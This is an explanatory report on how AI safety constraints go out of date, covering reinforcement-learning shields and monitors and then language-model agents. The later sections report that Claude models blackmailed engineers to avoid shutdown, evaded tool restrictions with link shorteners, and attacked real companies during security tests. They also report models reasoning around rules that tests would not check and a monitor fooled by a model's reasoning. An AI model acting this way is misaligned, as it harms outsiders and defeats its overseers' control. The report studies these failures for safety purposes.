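Preparing for wet roads cuts the lane's capacity by 45%, and preparing for ice, which might allow braking of only 1 m/s², cuts it by 85%. Someone has to decide whether to include ice, and the guarantee does not cover any conditions they leave out. A robust constraint can therefore also go out of date. Tomashevskiy makes this criticism of robust methods, which typically assume that engineers can specify the set of possible environments in advance and that this set will stay valid.

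Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, put a number on the price when constraints can change arbitrarily. Their algorithm keeps the average violation shrinking toward zero, but guarantees only a fraction of the reward that an unconstrained agent could earn:

guaranteed fraction = ρ / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the margin, from 0 to 1, by which the safest policy meets the constraints in its worst case. The fraction comes from mixing two policies. Suppose the most rewarding policy exceeds the limit by 1 and the safest stays below it by ρ. An agent that uses the most rewarding policy in ρ/(1 + ρ) of episodes and the safest in the rest meets the limit on average. The guaranteed fraction is 20% if ρ is 0.25 and reaches its maximum of 50% when ρ is 1. Good episodes can again offset bad ones, so the agent gives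 up this much reward without a guarantee that each episode meets the limit.

Sometimes no action is safe in every environment. Suppose a car's camera shows a dark shape on the road that could be a shadow or a person, while a truck follows close behind. Braking hard may cause a collision if the shape is a shadow, and continuing may kill someone if it is a person. A rule that forbids every action that might cause harm leaves the car with no permitted action. Engineers have to either prevent the situation, for example by having the car slow down gradually when a truck follows too closely, or decide in advance which risk to accept.

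## Can an agent safely update its own constraints?

A car that could tell how well its brakes would work could adjust its minimum following distance to suit road conditions, instead of staying 50 m back in all weather. Several researchers proposed agents of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Engineers set a fixed safety goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the agent works out the concrete limit. It estimates the current context (the conditions that affect safety), forecasts how that context will change, and recalculates the limit to match.

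At 20 m/s, a car that recalculates its minimum following distance can keep a 25 m gap on a dry road and start widening it to 50 m when it forecasts rain. But if it fails to detect that the road is wet, it stays at 25 m, closer than the fixed limit of 30 m allowed. Recalculating the limit replaces a fixed assumption about braking with the agent's estimate of current conditions, so safety now depends on how well the agent detects changes in them.

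### From a forecast to a limit

Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ (May 2026) controls a simulated car merging onto a highway. The context consists of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. LILAC+ forecasts the next context from counts of how often each context has followed another, with a bias toward the current one continuing.

LILAC+'s context-based constraints then use the forecast to set minimum gaps, a minimum time to collision and a maximum closing speed, all of which can become stricter in dense traffic.

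Its adaptation-speed constraints depend on whether the agent can keep up with the forecast change:

ρ = required adaptation speed / achievable adaptation speed

The required speed is the difference between the current and forecast contexts, divided by the number of steps between them. The achievable speed comes from the largest recent change that the agent handled without an emergency fallback. If the context will move 6 units in 10 steps and the agent has managed 0.4 units per step, the ratio of required to achievable speed, ρ, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. LILAC+ tightens the limits whenever ρ is above 1.

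The third mechanism, called soft-to-hard constraints, divides a budget for total harm into a limit for each step:

limit per step = (remaining budget / remaining steps) / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With 6 units of budget and 30 steps left, the limit is 6/30 = 0.2 when R is 0 and ρ is at most 1. If R is 1, ρ is 1.5 and both weights are 1, the limit falls to 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. The limit stops the agent from using its whole budget in one risky maneuver.

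An action has to satisfy all three types of constraint. If the agent proposes one that doesn't, LILAC+ replaces it with a permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted.

### How much adaptation adds

Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained agent and one with fixed constraints under the strongest changes in conditions. The table shows averages over 30 runs from 10 random seeds. Violations are the number of time steps with a safety violation.

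| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints account for 98% of the reduction in violations. Adaptation removes two-thirds of the violations that remain and lowers the reward by another 8%. Fixed constraints prevent about 2.8 violations for each point of reward lost, compared with about 0.3 for adaptation. Adaptation may still be worthwhile if the remaining violations are serious.

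The comparison includes only one fixed limit, so a stricter one might have achieved the same result. But LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance from other vehicles than the agent with fixed constraints did, which suggests that it was not simply more cautious all the time.

A bigger problem is that LILAC+'s detector reads the current context directly from the simulator instead of inferring it. The experiment therefore shows what an agent could gain from knowing the context, but not whether it could work out the context itself. The method's guarantees also assume that the context estimates and forecasts are accurate and that a safe action or fallback is always available.

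Tomashevskiy's forecasting method of September 2026 does infer the context. One neural network estimates it from the car's first few movements on each trip, and a second forecasts it for at least the next ten trips. A third makes a deliberately pessimistic prediction of the clearance around the car. A filter then tests possible maneuvers in a simple model of the car and accepts only those that stay safe in every context within the forecast's error bounds.

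The table combines results from two learning algorithms, each trained with three seeds, on the same merging task. Conditions have a 30% chance of changing between trips.

| Safety layer | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Current context only | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without calibrated error bounds | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

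Here the fixed constraint provides only 62% of the reduction. Adaptation doesn't lower the reward. Forecasting adds little by itself, but calibrating the forecast's error bounds eliminates about 90% of the remaining collisions.

Adapting to change accounts for only part of this improvement. When conditions stayed the same, the full method still reduced collisions from about 5.5% to 0.21%, perhaps because the filter checks maneuvers several steps ahead. Conditions change only between trips, so the car never has to detect rain that starts halfway through one.

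The method also reduced collisions by 87% to 96% on three road layouts that Tomashevskiy held out for testing. This range assumes that two rows in the paper's summary table are swapped, because the figures labeled highway driving match the average of the detailed merging results.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under it, the car stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context is outside the error bounds and q is the chance that a clearance prediction is too optimistic. If α is 5%, q is 1% and n is 10, the probability is at least 85%. Over 100 steps, the allowed failure probabilities add up to 105%, so the lower bound is negative and provides no guarantee.

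*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, July 2026) makes the speed of adaptation the main constraint. It treats a future situation as unsafe if the agent cannot adapt to it in time, even if an agent that had already adapted could handle it. Grid operators apply similar reasoning when they decide how much inertia they need.

This method learns a representation of the context from recent movements and forecasts how far the context will shift. It compares the forecast with the shifts from which the agent recovered quickly enough in training. If the forecast shift is larger, a shield restricts the agent's actions, and a penalty in the reward discourages risky ones. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over 10 seeds.

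| Agent | First 1,000 steps after a change | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combination did best soon after a change, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the shield alone. The shield alone did better on the other two measures. The experiment has no agent with fixed constraints, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from tracking adaptation speed. It also lacks a full analysis of how well the agents did the driving task.

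The time windows are another weakness. Conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so about 500 more changes would occur in the first 1,000 steps after any given change. This probably explains why the unprotected agent's violation rate was almost the same in the early and late windows. The results provide little evidence about how an agent recovers from a single change.

Tomashevskiy is the sole author of all three papers, which rely mainly on the same simulated merging task, so they do not independently confirm one another. There is separate evidence that changes are risky for a learning agent. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a standard constrained agent violated its constraints in a burst when its task changed, even though the definition of safety stayed the same. An agent designed to retain earlier learning avoided the burst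 but seemed to perform somewhat worse.

### Detecting a change without being told

Outside a simulator, an agent has to infer changes from noisy measurements. A common statistical test for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose a car measures its wheel slip once a second, and a wet road raises the average reading by one standard deviation. If z is the latest reading, in standard deviations above the dry-road average, the car updates a running total S:

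S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

On a dry road, z averages zero, so the total tends to fall back to zero. On a wet road, z averages 1 and the total rises by about 0.5 per second. The car raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings, where h is the threshold. A threshold of 6.9 therefore gives at most about one false alarm per 1,000 readings, or every 17 minutes, and detects the wet road after about 6.9/0.5 = 14 seconds. Raising the threshold to 13.8 lowers that limit to about one false alarm per million readings, or every 12 days, but doubles the delay to 28 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 560 m in that time with a gap that may be too short.

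A better algorithm can't avoid this trade-off, because the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay = ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of readings between false alarms and D measures how much evidence each reading provides after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the detector has to accumulate ln(γ) units of evidence and gets D units per reading on average. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives the same law for the case where false alarms are very rare. If the readings follow a normal distribution and only their average changes, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations.

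| Shift in the average reading | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 readings | Delay with one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3.5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 standard deviation | 14 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 55 seconds | 111 seconds |

Halving the shift quadruples the time needed to detect it. If wet and dry roads produce identical readings, D is zero and the agent can never tell them apart, as in the earlier example of two worlds that look the same.

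Conformal prediction instead uses an agent's recent prediction errors to set a margin for its next prediction. Given t past errors and an acceptable failure rate δ, the agent sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

q = (t + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error will be within that margin at least 95% of the time if it comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones.

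A change in the environment violates that condition. Suppose the car's predictions are wrong by up to 2 m on dry roads and by 10 m on wet ones, and it bases the margin on its last 99 errors. When the road becomes wet, the margin stays at 2 m or less until those 99 errors include five from the wet road, then rises to 10 m. With a failure rate of 1%, the margin is the largest of the 99 errors, so it rises after one bad prediction. But one unusual error can then keep the margin wide for the next 99 predictions.

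### Shields that learn or repair their model

Other research groups have built shields that adapt. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, have a simulated robot infer the effects of hidden properties such as friction and mass from its own movements. This is the step that LILAC+ skips. The shield predicts where each possible action would lead and subtracts a conformal error margin:

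safety score = predicted clearance − 2 × L × error margin

L is the most the clearance can change per unit of error, and the factor of 2 allows for errors about both the robot and its surroundings. If L is 1 and the predicted clearance is 5 m, the shield allows the action with an error margin of 2 m and blocks it with a margin of 3 m. The limit therefore tightens automatically when the predictions get worse.

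Kwon and colleagues compared their method with six established ones and gave those six the true values of the hidden properties. Their method had to infer the effects of these properties but still balanced safety and reward better, including in tests with values outside the training range. This is stronger evidence than LILAC+ provides that an agent can adapt without being told the context. However, they used only three seeds, and the hidden properties changed only between episodes. If no action passes the check, the shield chooses the one with the best score, which may still be unsafe. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if people trust the safety bounds in conditions that the training data did not cover.

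A shield can also prevent an agent from gathering the evidence it needs to relax a limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that learn outcome probabilities while the agent acts. Suppose the estimated chance that an action leads to danger is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, so the agent gets no more data about it. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, which provides more data but exposes the agent to the danger.

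If the observed rate is 10%, the agent needs about 185 tries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 20%, using the same statistical inequality as Brorholt and colleagues for a single action. If a shield blocks the action after 20 tries, the agent can never collect enough data to reach that confidence. Britain's grid operator faced a similar problem with its inertia limit and planned to lower it in reversible stages. The learning shield also relies on the environment staying the same, so it can make up for missing knowledge at the start but is not designed to handle later changes.

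*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewrites the rule itself. In one example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when methane is present, to prevent an explosion. The original shield is based on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

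The system detects that the assumption has failed, pauses the agent and searches for a new specification that it can satisfy. It first weakens the assumptions, then the safety rules if necessary. In this case, it changes the first rule so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. In tests where high water and methane could occur together, the repaired shield always complied with the new rules, while the original shields failed.

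Georgescu and colleagues score each agent against the repaired rules, which partly explains that success rate. The repaired rules allow the mine to flood while methane is present. Preventing an explosion is probably the right priority, but the software has weakened part of the safety goal, which raises the question of who should authorize such a change. The failure was also easy to detect because the agent could directly observe both water and methane, whereas nobody could detect the failure of Germany's 50.2 Hz rule from one solar plant's sensors.

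### Monitoring an assumption and stopping

An agent can also monitor its assumptions without rewriting its own limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what each monitor checks and what happens when it raises an alarm. For the car's braking, the plan might be:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The road allows braking at 8 m/s² |
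| Signal and update rate | Wheel slip, once a second |
| Threshold | A CUSUM total of 6.9 |
| Response and deadline | Increase the gap to 50 m within 10 seconds |
| Authority | The fleet's safety engineer confirms that the old gap is safe again |

If detection takes 14 seconds, the car could be too close for 24 seconds in total. Monitors can also fail because of outdated information, wrong thresholds or so many alerts that people stop responding. The paper therefore recommends keeping basic protection on the machine itself in case central monitoring fails.

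In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. The arm has a risk score that should not rise, on average, from one step to the next. The monitor in effect starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the score rising. If the assumption holds, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. A large stake is therefore evidence that the assumption has failed, so the arm stops and locks its joints.

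The researchers ran the arm 180 times with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant force pushing its hand. They compared three alarm thresholds.

| Stake needed to raise an alarm | Runs in which the arm left its safe area |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 46.11% |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 during the run | 36.11% |
| 10 throughout | 22.22% |
| Rises from about 4 to 10 during the run | 10.56% |

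The lowest initial threshold prevented the most unsafe runs, but it raises the upper bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. No fault-free run triggered an alarm in this test. In some runs with faults, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it.

Stopping works as a fallback for a robot arm, but a car that stops on a highway creates a new danger, and a grid operator cannot simply switch off the grid. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished. With the lowest initial threshold, the arm completed its task in only 5.56% of faulty runs, compared with 6.67% without the monitor.

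Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's movements. After the correction, the arm completed 56.11% of its tasks and left the safe area in 0.56% of runs, although they tested it from the same starting positions. The monitoring procedure allows such updates only between runs, so a person could review a change before the arm moves again.

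## Do language-model agents face the same problem?

A language-model agent is a model, such as Anthropic's Claude, connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and use websites, sometimes for hours without supervision. The companies that build and use these agents limit them with written instructions, lists of permitted tools and files, principles taught in training, and filters that check actions. Each kind of limit depends on facts that can change while the limit stays the same.

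### Four kinds of limit

Written instructions are the simplest case. Suppose a company tells its agent that it may delete anything in a test database, because all the records there are invented. Months later, an engineer copies real orders into the database to investigate a bug. The instruction now lets the agent destroy real data.

Lists of permitted tools and files don't rely on the agent's understanding, because other software enforces them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that can change files only in the folder for login code. But such a list names a folder, and whether the agent should have access usually depends on what the folder contains. If an agent may share anything in a folder of product manuals and somebody saves a customer list there, the agent can send out the customer list without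 breaking a rule. If somebody moves the manuals to a new folder, the rule wrongly stops the agent from sharing them.

Developers also train models on examples and documents that show how they should behave. The resulting limit is stored in the model's parameters, so nobody can read it to find out what it assumes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such training went out of date. Most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tool use, which had been enough while people mainly used models for chat. But when researchers gave the models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible.

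Filters on actions resemble the shields described earlier, but without a mathematical guarantee. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each action that no explicit permission covers. If the action matches a blocking rule, the classifier denies it and tells the agent why. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. The explicit permissions are a weak point because the classifier never checks the actions they cover. Suppose a team permits uploads to its internal software server, and an administrator later sets that server to copy everything to a public website. The agent's uploads would then become public without being checked.

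An agent can also get around a limit that has not gone out of date. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to evade restrictions in its web-fetching tool. Link shorteners are much older than these agents, so the restrictions probably had this gap from the start.

### Agents told that they had no internet access

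Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden data. Each model's instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that it had no internet access, but it did. An outside partner had built the exercises, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic left the environment connected.

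The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. Safety therefore depended on isolation:

permission to attack ∧ no connection to real systems ⇒ no outsider is harmed

The models responded to the real systems in different ways.

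| Model | How it treated the real systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Described them as simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | Broke into one outside system, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company but treated it as part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered users' records |
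| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated them as part of the exercise | Took over an outside machine and read one person's data |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The internal research model did better, but it still labeled only 31% of the evidence as real while testing its surroundings, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

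Some of this gap is reasonable, because a model that has been told it has no internet access should need stronger evidence than a copy that hasn't. But Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

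Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When Anthropic added a line saying the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 made a different false assumption. It acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it had permission to act against the company's website, because the site was reachable from the exercise and the company's name nearly matched its fictional target's. In replays, it acted against the website about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and almost all of those cases involved only reading data. A direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

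Unlike the car that could not tell a wet road from a dry one, these models had evidence that should have changed their behavior.

### Stale constraint, configuration error or misaligned model?

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what it said. Anthropic now considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but concluded that the error had exposed misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The two problems it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify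 continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

The incidents do not quite meet the definition of a stale constraint. The assumption that the test environment was isolated seems to have been false from the start of each run, which would make the instructions defective rather than out of date. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the environment was isolated at first and that somebody connected it later. The instructions would fail the compliance test used for grid accidents, because a model could attack an outside company without breaking any explicit limit on its targets.

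Faulty instructions do not fully explain the harm, however, because other models behaved differently when given the same instructions. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. The replays suggest that the outcome depended heavily on the model, although they covered only one step and the other two models were continuing a record of Mythos 5's actions rather than their own.

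Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. This kind of behavior therefore does not require an accidental internet connection, but the two sets of tests were too different to show how much the accident contributed.

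The best diagnosis of these incidents is a configuration error combined with a misaligned model. Anthropic has an interest in how the incidents look, but its September account is more credible because it is less favorable to its models than the July one. Anthropic has also given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or making excuses. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tools indicated that the model was also representing the environment as real. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. Clearer evidence could correct a mistake but would do little against a tendency to explain evidence away,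 so the remedy depends on which it was.

Training may have contributed to the problem. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias models toward concluding that they are in a simulation when unsure. In some training tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by correctly saying that a website was fake. Such a habit is harmless in training but dangerous on the real internet, so it is more like a stale constraint than the instructions are. But Anthropic found no definite cause, and this behavior appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes.

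The false premise could also have misled a safety monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning. The monitor had accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated, so a monitor that reads an agent's account of the world does not check that account independently.

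Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated that their environment was fake, which was true. A simulation cannot fully test how a model behaves when it wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation.

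### When a valid rule loses its force

Li and colleagues study a different problem, which they call constraint drift. An agent may start with a sound rule but stop following it as it summarizes its work, passes tasks to other agents or uses tools. In one example, the rule "do not delete outside auth" ("auth" is the folder for login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a later summary. In another, an agent with permission only to read files passes on a task, and the next agent treats it as permission to edit them.

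A stale constraint fails because the world has changed, but a rule that is still valid can also fail if it is lost or distorted on its way to the agent that needs it. Somebody has to revise the stale constraint, whereas the valid rule has to reach every agent intact.

Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule outside the agents' conversations, as a digitally signed record with a scope, a version number and an expiry date. Before an important action, software checks the action against the current version. This would stop an agent from relying on a faulty summary. But the software checks only that the agent has the latest version, not that the rule still fits current conditions. If customer data has since been added to a folder of manuals, the system would still give every agent the outdated permission. An expiry date helps only if somebody reconsiders the rule before renewing it.

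The experiment tests only part of this theory. It uses 4,979 recorded tasks from a collection called AgentLeak, in which groups of agents handled private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. The table shows the share of tasks in which forbidden information appeared in each place.

| Where software checks for private information | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of these |
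|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| All three places | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Checking only the final answer makes the system look much safer but removes almost none of the exposure. This is good evidence for checking internal messages too, but weaker evidence for constraint drift. An agent that leaks information in a message may have lost the rule, or it may never have applied the rule to messages. Li and colleagues also worked from recordings, so the agents could not react when the software removed information. They did not test whether rules get weaker through delegation.

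Anthropic's investigation provides more direct evidence, although it involves single agents. Researchers edited Mythos 5's record to include a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when it had taken one step since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. The reminder was still in the record word for word, but the model's continued activity weakened its effect.

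Summaries also affected how the model described its situation. During long runs, software replaces the earlier record with a summary so that the model does not run out of space. When researchers asked, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in roughly 5% to 25% of its answers before the first summary, almost never after it, and in about 40% after the second.

### Fixed rules or explained purposes?

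Suppose a company forbids its agent from sending files from folder A, which contains customer data, and later moves the data to folder B. An agent that knows only the rule will protect folder A and may send the customer data from folder B. If it also knows the reason for the rule, it can work out that folder B now needs protection.

The same reasoning would suggest that folder A is now safe to share, but acting on that conclusion is riskier. Protecting folder B unnecessarily causes some inconvenience, whereas sharing folder A by mistake, perhaps because the agent missed a few remaining files, exposes customers' data. An agent could therefore use its understanding of a rule's purpose to be more careful, but not to relax the rule.

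Supporters of fixed rules worry that an agent able to reason about purposes can also reason its way out of a valid rule. Mythos 5 shows that the worry is justified. Early in the incident, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real public repository would be an attack and would not be acceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.

Models can also reason their way around fixed rules. Anthropic looked for cases in Mythos 5's training where the model recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. In about 42% of these cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In another 13%, the model looked for a loophole in the wording. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted files, is more dependable if separate software enforces it.

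The wording of a rule also affects how easily it goes out of date. "Attack only the systems named in your task" depends on fewer assumptions than an instruction that relies on isolation, and would have protected outsiders whether or not the test was connected to the internet. Such a rule at the start of the exercises might have prevented some of the harm, though the reminder experiment suggests that its effect could have faded over runs of 10 hours or more.

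Anthropic has moved toward explaining purposes. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution, which described how the model should behave, focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgment about particular situations. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues offer some support for the change. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and tested it in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

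| Training | Rate of misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also include ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only offers guidance. Training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The reasoning in the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%.

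These experiments do not isolate the effect of explaining reasons. The instructions used to produce the examples with ethical reasoning also encouraged honesty, openness and deference to people, any of which could have helped. The researchers also didn't test whether the model could detect that a rule's purpose had lapsed. The results show that training with reasons can carry over to new dilemmas, which recognizing an outdated rule would require, but the two skills are not the same.

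Researchers also disagree about how reliably such training carries over. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey (2026) states in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey offers this as a general judgment, not a new experimental result, but wrote it seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and drew on experience with newer models. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same weakness in some of their own training, where examples close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. They also reported that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 was therefore probably trained with these methods, yet it still attacked a real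 company.

What a model learns from examples may depend on the explanations it was trained on first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then gave them examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. A poor explanation could therefore lead a model to draw the wrong lesson from good examples.

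Opus 4.7 illustrates how an agent can know a constraint's purpose without using it. When researchers asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. But in replays without such questions, its reasoning mentioned permission or ownership only 1.5% of the time. Explaining a constraint's purpose would be more useful if the agent were also prompted to check it, for example by a required question before any action that affects a new system.

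People would also need to see how the agent reached its conclusion, and that is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such an agent decided that a rule no longer served its purpose, its written explanation might leave out what drove the decision.

An agent could question a rule that seems out of date while continuing to obey it. The most effective instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used to generate training examples took this approach to rules the model found unjust. It told the model to object openly to those rules and argue for changing them, but to leave the final decision to people.

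For that, an agent needs a way to raise the problem or stop work. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a new instruction that allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four steps of finding that its assigned target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to stop when its target became unreachable, but the command to end the task did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run in which it broke into an outside system.

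## Who should be able to change an agent's limits, and on what evidence?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. The agent may order at most 200 vials of a strong painkiller a week, because the hospital uses about 180 and larger orders could hide theft. Then 250 vials a week start leaving the storeroom. The limit is out of date if a new surgical ward needs the extra 70, but it is still useful if somebody is stealing them. The agent sees only the storeroom's records, which look the same in both cases.

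An agent that can change its own limits might settle on a convenient explanation, much as Claude Mythos 5 decided that the internet was simulated, but one that can't has to obey a limit even when everybody knows it is wrong. The hospital could keep the limit fixed until people change it, or let the agent report a problem without acting on it. It could also let the agent tighten the limit by itself but loosen it only after a review, or let it revise the limit freely in pursuit of a fixed goal.

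The table shows how each arrangement works out if the storeroom has 300 spare vials, the next scheduled review is ten weeks away, and a special review takes four weeks.

| Arrangement | If a new ward needs the vials | If somebody is stealing them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Stock runs out after six weeks | Nobody investigates until stock runs out |
| Report only | People raise the limit with 100 spare vials left | People find the theft with 100 spare vials left |
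| Automatic tightening, to 100 a week | Stock runs out after two weeks | There is less to steal, but stock still runs out after two weeks |
| Self-revision, to 250 a week | No shortage | The agent keeps replacing the stolen vials |

### Limits that only people can change

If separate software enforces a fixed limit, neither the agent's own reasoning nor an attacker who deceives the agent can raise it. People can also predict what the agent will do, which makes the agent easier to check.

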